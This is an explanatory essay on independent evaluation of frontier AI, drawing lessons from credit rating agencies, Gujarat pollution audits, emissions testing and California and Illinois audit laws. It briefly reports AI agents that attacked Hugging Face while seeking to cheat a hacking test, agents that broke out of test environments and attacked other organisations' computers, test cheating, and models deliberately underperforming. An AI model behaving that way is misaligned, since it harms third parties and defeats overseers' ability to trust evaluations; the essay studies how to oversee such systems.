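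METR's staff have described a similar pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat the test. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR took no payment, though the investigators used an estimated $400,000 of free computing credits.

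OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from the review. It could redact non-public information, and it commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, but stood by their substantive conclusions.

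The arrangement also had strengths. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They found that OpenAI hadn't redacted anything important to their conclusions, apart from the cases marked in the report. If the relationship had been bad, the report might have been more sharply worded but contained much less information.

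METR has also criticised a developer without losing its access. In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected to the report's use of a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Three months later Anthropic let METR begin the study of research acceleration. Anthropic could have refused, though, and one developer's tolerance doesn't guarantee evaluators access.

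Evaluators' access also depends on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

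OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

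The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling confidential information, but it can also use confidentiality rules as a pretext. The effect on evaluators may be similar in both cases. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong will probably be more cautious with METR, and METR can't tell how much people withhold. Written rules on what staff may share, also shown to the evaluator, would reduce this problem and take little effort.

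Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. This would make commercial testers less dependent on their clients, who can now take their business elsewhere. It would make less difference to METR, which already works unpaid but needs companies to give it access. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking each company to give several groups the same access as its own safety staff, with full editorial control for evaluators. If one group then softened its findings to be invited back, another might still report the problems in full.

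### Faster than governments at changing tests

METR published its time-horizon measure in March 2025, enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and revised the set again in November. The government's five-star car ratings went far longer without a revision, and federal rules usually take years to write. On this evidence, evaluators change their tests much faster than governments change comparable tests or rules.

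METR and other evaluators still haven't changed their tests fast enough. From about March to November 2026, METR's main test could measure the best models only very roughly. A car industry test that was eight months behind would have been practically new, but at a four-month doubling time, AI models' time horizons had quadrupled in that period.

Being private does not fully explain METR's speed, because publicly backed experts have also moved quickly when they were only reporting evidence. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, first came out in January 2025 as a yearly publication. By October its leaders had decided that once a year was too slow and issued an update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5 to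 about 25 percent that year.

METR is similarly free to change its tests because no law makes a model's release depend on its score. It can drop a task, change how it scores cheating or replace the measure without holding a consultation. If a licence or a release date depended on the result, developers would want notice of changes and a right of appeal, and their objections could delay an update, as carmakers' objections delayed the new star ratings. METR also doesn't risk losing clients by making its tests harder, unlike a private regulator whose clients could leave for a rival with an easier test.

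## Credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis

Unlike METR, credit rating agencies have paying clients who can leave. An agency grades bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, based on its estimate of how likely the borrower is to repay. The safest grade is AAA. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Investors paid for the grades until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds. Issuers also choose which agencies to hire.

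Governments used these grades in regulation. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains that international banking rules required banks to hold only half as much capital to absorb losses on AAA securities as on other investment-grade securities. Other rules required pension funds and insurers to hold highly rated assets. The US Senate inquiry *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concluded that such rules pressured agencies to inflate their grades so that these investors would be allowed to buy the securities.

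### How risky mortgages became AAA bonds

A mortgage-backed security is a bond that pays investors out of a pool of home loans. The bank that assembles the pool divides it into slices. When borrowers stop paying, the losses fall on the junior slice first and the senior slice last, so the senior slice can be much safer than the loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does the same with a pool of bonds or other debts. Before the crisis, many CDOs held the riskier slices of mortgage-backed securities.

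Coval and colleagues illustrate the method with two bonds. Each pays $1 or nothing, and each has a 10 percent chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two slices for a dollar each. The junior slice fails if either bond defaults, and the senior slice fails only if both do. The chance of that is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the two defaults. The correlation is 0 if the defaults are independent and 1 if the bonds always default together.

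| Each bond's chance of default | Correlation | Senior slice's chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |

If an agency assumes the first row but the last row is correct, it underestimates the risk of each bond by a factor of two and the risk of the senior slice by a factor of twelve. Defaults on home loans are correlated because a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once, and the pools often combined loans from the same places and years.

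Building a CDO from slices of other CDOs magnifies the effect of errors in the estimated chance of default. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and made a new CDO from the pools' middle slices. The middle slice of the new CDO qualified for a AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' chance of default to 7.5 percent, its rating dropped to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. At 10 percent, the slice lost half its expected value.

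### Old data and new loans

Lending to subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so the agencies had little data on how such loans performed in bad times. In March 2007 Fitch told an investment firm that its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said the models "would break down completely" if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period.

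House prices were only part of the problem. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a statistical model to subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, even for loans made between 2001 and 2004, when house prices were rising. The error grew as lenders sold more of their loans to investors.

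Rajan and colleagues argue that selling the loans changed how lenders chose borrowers. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure. But a lender that sells it receives a price based on the credit score and other figures the buyer can check, so finding out more takes time and earns nothing. Two borrowers with the same score, one from 1998 and one from 2006, were therefore not equally likely to repay. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006.

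When Rajan and colleagues kept refitting the model to newer loans and allowed for changes in house prices, about half of the error remained. So regular updates would have helped, but borrowers take time to default, and lenders had changed their behaviour by the time the data came in. S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007, when the market was already collapsing.

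This is fairly clear evidence that the measure had gone out of date, because the researchers built the model themselves and had no client to please. An honest agency relying on similar data would also have been wrong.

The agencies blamed an unprecedented fall in house prices. Moody's told the Senate that it had raised its loss expectations for subprime loans by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) examines whether the agencies had kept up with the risk. It covers 3,144 mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90 percent of such deals, and estimates the risk of each from information available when the agencies rated it.

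Relative to the risk of the loans, the agencies became stricter until 2004 and then more generous from early 2005 to mid-2007. Loans got riskier in that later period, but the share of each deal with a high rating stayed about the same. Deals with many poorly documented loans did worse than their ratings implied in every year of the study, and some of this was visible in public data before the crisis. That weakens the agencies' defence, since they could have noticed the pattern without predicting a crash. But Ashcraft and colleagues don't claim to have proved that fees were the reason. Standards fell when the volume of deals was highest, which fits both a desire for fees and overworked staff using old assumptions.

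### Evidence on who pays

Comparing grades for the same bonds under different payment models makes it easier to tell whether charging issuers leads to leniency. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers, then rose until there was no difference. Moody's grades served as the control, because anything that made bonds safer in general should have raised them too.

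S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same episode more favourably. It found that after the change, agencies paid by issuers came to predict defaults better and earlier than agencies paid by investors. The higher grades might therefore reflect better information. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can learn more from a paying client and still inflate its grade. But better information should also lower some grades, so it doesn't easily explain why the increases went to the bonds with the most money at stake.

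The effect was larger in CDOs. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three agencies. The share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA was on average 12.1 percentage points higher than its own model allowed, and 84 percent of the adjustments were upward.

The agency made its largest adjustments to the deals with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed 42.6 percent to be rated AAA, and the agency rated 69.4 percent AAA. In the top fifth, the model allowed about 85 percent, and the agency added almost nothing.

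Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for overruling the agency's model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, didn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later, which suggests that analysts weren't correcting the model's mistakes. If the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the AAA slices would on average have been rated BBB.

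*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that rating shopping, which critics often blame, can't fully explain the agencies' generous CDO ratings. In rating shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for a grade and hires the most generous. If that were the whole explanation, slices with AAA grades from both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than slices with only one, because an issuer with two top grades hadn't needed to hide a bad one. Instead, they defaulted more often. The two agencies frequently disagreed about correlations and even about the quality of the assets, yet typically gave AAA to the same share of a CDO. Each tended to adjust its results upward when the other used more lenient assumptions, which the paper calls catering. When an agency matched its rival's rating this way, the issuer didn't have to switch.

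Some analysts knew that their measurements were inadequate. In a 2007 message that Coval and colleagues quote from a government examination, one analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Her agency had a commercial reason to keep using its out-of-date model.

### Downgrades and losses

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in January 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Only six private companies had that rating in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

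However, a downgrade is only a revised forecast, and many of the downgraded bonds kept paying investors. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises a study by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who tracked mortgage-backed securities without a government guarantee through 2013. Total losses were under $350 billion, about 6.5 percent of the securities' value before the crisis, and AAA subprime securities did comparatively well. The original grades on those securities were less wrong than the downgrades suggest.

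That study didn't cover CDOs, which did far worse. In 2007, Merrill Lynch sold 30 AAA slices of CDOs built from mortgages and similar debts, and by 2008, 27 had fallen to junk. The ratings failed worst where banks had sliced the same loans more than once, as the simulation would predict.

### What public regulators did

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the agencies their official status, but a law barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or the methods behind them. Bank regulators had more freedom but still used the agencies' ratings to decide how much capital banks needed, which in effect copied the agencies' errors into their own rules. In 2005 a committee of central banks considered whether having issuers pay for ratings was a bigger problem for the new products than for ordinary bonds. It decided it probably wasn't, partly because agencies would want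 to protect their reputations.

Government supervisors missed the same risks, even though issuers didn't pay them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, officials believed that the new products had spread risk, but the products had concentrated it. The Federal Reserve could have set stricter mortgage lending standards but didn't, despite warnings. Supervisors rated banks as sound shortly before the banks collapsed. The commission also found that financial firms could choose among regulators, which led to "a race to the weakest supervisor". Letting companies choose who oversees them can therefore weaken public regulation too.

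In May 2010 the Senate voted to create a board, overseen by the SEC, that would decide which agency rated each new structured product. But the final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, only told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board. Researchers have tested a similar way of assigning pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Dodd-Frank kept the ban on regulating the substance of ratings, but it told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. It also created an SEC office to examine each rating agency every year and required rating agencies to disclose more about their methods and past accuracy. In Clark and Hadfield's view, the government couldn't credibly threaten the rating agencies because it depended on them. Removing ratings from the rules reduced that dependence.

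Issuers still choose and pay the agencies. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the law had done little about this conflict of interest, and the debate continued with *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023). Lucas accepts that shopping for ratings inflates them but argues that ending payment by issuers wouldn't be enough to make them accurate. The capital rules before the crisis support this argument, because banks needed less capital when they bought AAA bonds and so would also have had a reason to want high ratings if they had paid for them.

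### How far the comparison with AI goes

Critics of private AI verifiers use the rating agencies as a warning, as Scholl does in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The case is evidence against the hope that fees will pay for better tests. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported that the three agencies' combined revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year. Yet the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's lacked the resources to do its job despite record profits. An agency with better models would have given fewer AAA grades and lost business, so it had little reason to pay for better models.

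Competition didn't produce much variety in methods either. All three agencies sold or distributed rating tools based on versions of the same statistical model. If several AI regulators used the same public tests, they could all miss the same danger, and a second regulator's approval would add little assurance.

The banks that put CDOs together also had free access to the agencies' software, so they could work out a deal's likely rating before asking for one. An AI developer with a copy of a regulator's test could likewise work out how its system would probably score, which is a reason to keep part of the test secret, as in Clark and Hadfield's drone example. The mortgage lenders, who didn't need to cheat, stopped paying attention to whatever the buyers couldn't measure. AI developers under commercial pressure might do the same with risks that no test covers.

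But the rating agencies weren't private regulators in Clark and Hadfield's sense. They sold opinions and couldn't order a bank to make safer loans. The government set no maximum default rate for AAA bonds and had no system for removing agencies that exceeded it. The crisis shows what can happen when private assessors have legal weight and almost no oversight, but it doesn't show whether government audits of their results would have kept the agencies honest.

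Such audits would have been much easier for mortgages than for frontier AI, where catastrophes are too rare to check ratings against. Millions of borrowers owe a payment every month, so an official comparing ratings with missed payments could have found some of the errors within a year or two of a deal.

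## An experiment with who pays pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Senate's plan to have a board assign rating agencies was never carried out, but economists have tested a similar idea on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment that they ran with the state's regulator in 2009 and 2010.

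Gujarat's High Court required outside pollution audits after farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the experiment. From 1996, each factory with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could fine or close the factory.

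The factories chose and paid their auditors. The rules included safeguards: audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But an honest audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), and factories paid 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

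### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor it had to use. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.

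In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, while keeping the average at 45,000 rupees per audit. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also used the rechecks to learn the true readings. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, typically ten days after the auditor. They audited a different class of factory, so they weren't competing for these clients. Near the end of the second year, they made the same visits to a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors didn't know that anyone might check. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor's readings can differ from the rechecks, but the differences should go in both directions.

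### False reports and actual pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors put 73 percent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19 percent. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, probably because writing down a number just under the limit cost an auditor less than taking a measurement.

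Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new system than in the old one. These firms had the same skills and equipment in both cases, so the new system must have worked largely by changing how auditors behaved, not just by attracting better ones.

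About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1 percent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine, however.

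The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories had cleaned up, but not enough to comply. This fits how the board enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70 percent of the time when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 percent of the time when a factory was less than 50 percent over. More accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to a penalty.

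### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The sample of 473 factories was too small for them to test every part separately and expect clear results.

They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some rechecks. If auditors received more money but nobody rechecked their work, they could keep the extra and go on inventing readings. And if the government assigned auditors but the fee was less than the cost of measuring, the auditors would have to skimp on measurements.

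There is some evidence about the separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution at its factories fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, as theories of incentive pay predict. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that rechecks helped by themselves. After the colleges rechecked one of an auditor's clients, that auditor became more accurate at factories under the old system.

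Italy provides better evidence on the effect of assigning auditors. Until a 2011 reform, mayors chose the auditors who oversaw their towns' budgets. Between 2012 and 2015, as existing terms expired, the government began assigning auditors by random draw. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting. Towns with randomly assigned auditors increased their debt repayments by 9 percent and their net budget surpluses by 8 percent, mostly by collecting more property tax.

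The reform also brought in many new auditors, who account for much of the effect in small towns. But the improvement was sizeable in larger towns too, and they could only receive auditors from the existing pool. Random assignment therefore seems to help even without the other changes made in Gujarat. The Italian study measured towns' finances, but not whether auditors' reports were accurate.

Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. The pollution board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait for the High Court, and random assignment and fixed fees began in January 2015. According to 3ie, as of 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to recheck the readings. A guaranteed fee gives auditors less reason to please the factory, but with little risk of a recheck, they also have little reason to do the work.

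Even with a strong experiment to draw on, public authorities took years to change who chose and paid the auditors, and other governments were slower than Gujarat's. Pollution boards in two other Indian states considered Gujarat's system and kept their existing rules. National rules issued in 2025 introduced independent auditors, and Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that officials will assign them to projects at random. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), companies can also hire auditors for their own compliance, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

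### Competition between New York's garages

In Gujarat, every factory under the old system could shop around for an auditor, so the experiment doesn't show whether auditors were more lenient where they had more rivals. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* addresses that question using vehicle emissions tests in New York State from 2007 to 2010. Because the state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, garages competed for customers by passing their cars instead of by charging less. They could then earn far more from servicing and repairs than from the tests.

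The researchers counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. After adjusting for the area and each car's make, model, age and mileage, they found that each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that amounts to passing about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The researchers estimate that competition led garages to pass at least 39,000 extra cars over the four years. New garages, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded to nearby rivals much more strongly than established ones.

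Bennett and colleagues inferred the leniency from pass rates, without retesting the cars. Garages also choose where to open, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't definitively prove that competition caused the difference. But they found two patterns that are hard to explain otherwise. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't pass more of them when other garages were nearby. The effect of competition also appeared only in cars built before 2001, which were easier to pass dishonestly.

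The difference between older and newer cars came from how many incomplete self-checks the test allowed. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but the computer then marks several self-checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 pass with two incomplete checks, and newer cars with only one. This slightly stricter test apparently removed most of the leniency that competition had encouraged. Supervision alone hadn't, even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010 and revoked 66 licences.

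The same problem has appeared under stricter regulation. Sweden's government designed its inspection market to discourage leniency. In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2022) studied 22.5 million inspections there and still found that inspectors were more lenient where competition was stronger.

### Rechecking an assessment of an AI system

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the Gujarat result as a reason for AI developers not to choose or pay their auditors directly, and it is right that the conflict of interest is similar. But in both Gujarat and New York, someone could cheaply repeat the measurement by a settled method. A college could return to the same chimney with the same instruments, and a second garage could test the same car. When second readings repeatedly showed much more pollution for one auditor's clients, the auditor was the likely cause of the discrepancy.

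A second team rechecking an assessment of an AI model would need the version that was tested. Developers update their models often, so they would have to keep a copy of that version and its safeguards. The team would also need enough time and computing power, and perhaps access to internal records. METR's ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5 was only preliminary, so a proper recheck could take weeks. If the model was already on sale, the team could do some of the testing as ordinary customers without warning the developer, much like the colleges' unannounced visits. This wouldn't work for models that a company uses only internally.

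The two teams would also have to agree on a method. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, so two honest teams could get very different results. They could reduce this problem by fixing the scoring rules in advance and repeating each test enough times to average out chance. The second team could also rescore the first team's saved transcripts, which would take little work and would expose a regulator that had ignored bad results. To catch one that had barely tried to get past the safeguards, the second team would have to run the tests again.

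There would be few AI assessments to compare. If five developers each released four models a year, rechecking 20 percent of the assessments would mean four rechecks a year, too few to rank regulators by accuracy. A government would do better to recheck every important assessment, even if that nearly doubled the cost of testing.

Changing who appoints and pays the assessor would be easier, because neither a pooled fee nor a California proposal to have the state assign evaluators requires anyone to know the right answer. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts fewer conflicts of interest when a public body appoints private auditors, but warns of delays and says the auditors may get less access to evidence than a public authority would. An auditor could still have a conflict if the developer bought other services from it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for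 more than a year if it needs a long time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would probably suit frontier AI.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends weaker protections, including disclosure of financial ties, limits on selling other services to clients, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. It also suggests that publishing the terms of the audit may improve quality where clients pay auditors directly. These measures are worth having, but the formal safeguards in Gujarat's old system achieved little while factories chose the auditors and almost nobody checked the readings.

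None of these remedies updates the test. An honest second laboratory would also have passed Volkswagen's diesel cars, because their software detected the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to AEI, a US think tank. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that data from cars on the road were much more reliable.

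Similarly, suppose an AI model refuses every request on a regulator's standard list, but outsiders have found a way past its safeguards that the list doesn't cover. A second team using the same list would get the same refusals and correctly conclude that the regulator had been honest, but the model would still be dangerous.

Paying regulators for accuracy could discourage them from updating their tests. Gujarat's formula paid auditors most when their readings matched the recheck. If a government used that formula for AI while its own team kept using an old test, a regulator that found a danger with a newer test would look inaccurate and lose money. The government's team would therefore have to repeat the original test to catch lenient regulators, and also try newer attacks to find out whether the test still works. The government would also have to pay regulators for finding real dangers that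 its own team had missed.

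## California and Illinois laws on independent AI audits

California and Illinois have both built their laws around safety frameworks, the plans developers write and publish for identifying and limiting severe risks from their models. From 2028, Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California has passed two laws on who may act as an auditor, but it does not yet require any developer to hire one. In Gujarat, engineering colleges rechecked auditors' work, but neither state has a government team to do this for AI auditors.

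### SB 53 and its yearly review

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut their models down. Several of those developers opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, as a compromise that requires transparency instead of giving the state control.

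The main duties in SB 53 fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a maximum level for that risk, so each developer decides how much is acceptable, and the law has no outcome goal in Hadfield and Clark's sense.

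The California Legislature also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of who and what the law covers every year, starting by January 2027. This is useful because a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model, can go out of date. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. But legislators would still have to pass any change, and the department doesn't have to judge whether the tests in developers' frameworks are any good.

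SB 53's definition of a reportable incident needed attention within nine months of the law taking effect. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. As CalMatters points out, SB 53 mainly requires companies to report incidents that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. A developer whose agents had broken into another company's systems without hurting anyone might have had nothing to report. This gap arose because legislators had not written the definition with this kind of incident in mind, rather than because anyone had been lenient. In September, Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition.

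Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argue that rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. It lets companies design their own precautions and lets government bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues don't think the law is enough, and they want California to strengthen its evaluators and get better information about incidents.

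California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether a developer follows its framework, and a state official reading a summary of a risk assessment can't easily tell what the developer left out. Illinois has tried to fill this gap.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 had been idle since April 2025, but it became law eight weeks after senators filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The House passed it on 27 May by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, and that it otherwise broadly follows the California and New York laws. The audits don't begin until January 2028, almost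 18 months after the signing.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

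The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

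These rules let the developer choose its auditor. No agency licenses the auditors or rechecks their findings, and a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year. The ban on paying for results doesn't prevent this. Gujarat's old system had stricter safeguards, and its auditors still wrote false reports.

State officials would also have trouble spotting a lenient auditor, because the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy of the report. They could see that one auditor found fewer problems than another, but the redactions might hide the reason.

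The audits should still be useful. A developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, protects the model's weights from theft and manages risks from using models internally. An auditor could discover that the developer had skipped a promised test or left a promised safeguard switched off. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare a developer's public account with its internal data. METR did something similar when it found that an Anthropic risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

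A yearly audit will usually cover several generations of a company's models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR was testing Opus 5.5 by September. This rapid turnover matters less for an audit of a company's practices than for a test of a model. If staff ignored the framework when they released a model in the spring, that is still worth knowing in December, even if nobody uses the model any more.

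### When a company rewrites its framework

An auditor can determine whether a company followed its framework, but the company can change the framework. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous ability, including the ability to persuade people. The revision stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment.

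Suppose an auditor had visited OpenAI in March 2025 and again in May, and found both times that the company hadn't tested its newest model for persuasion. This would have been a deviation from the company's framework in March but full compliance in May, even if the model and its effects on people were the same.

As well as loosening the framework, the revision named new subjects for research, including models that deliberately do badly on tests, which had become a more pressing worry since 2023. A company that could never change its framework would soon be following outdated rules. Coglianese and Crum favour a duty to plan, and its main advantage is this freedom to revise. But a company can also use that freedom to drop a test that its next model would fail, and an auditor who checks only compliance has no reason to object.

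Illinois requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days of making a material change. In principle, the company could therefore loosen a rule and release a model before the public sees why the rule changed. The auditor can check that the company published its reasons on time but is not required to say whether they are good.

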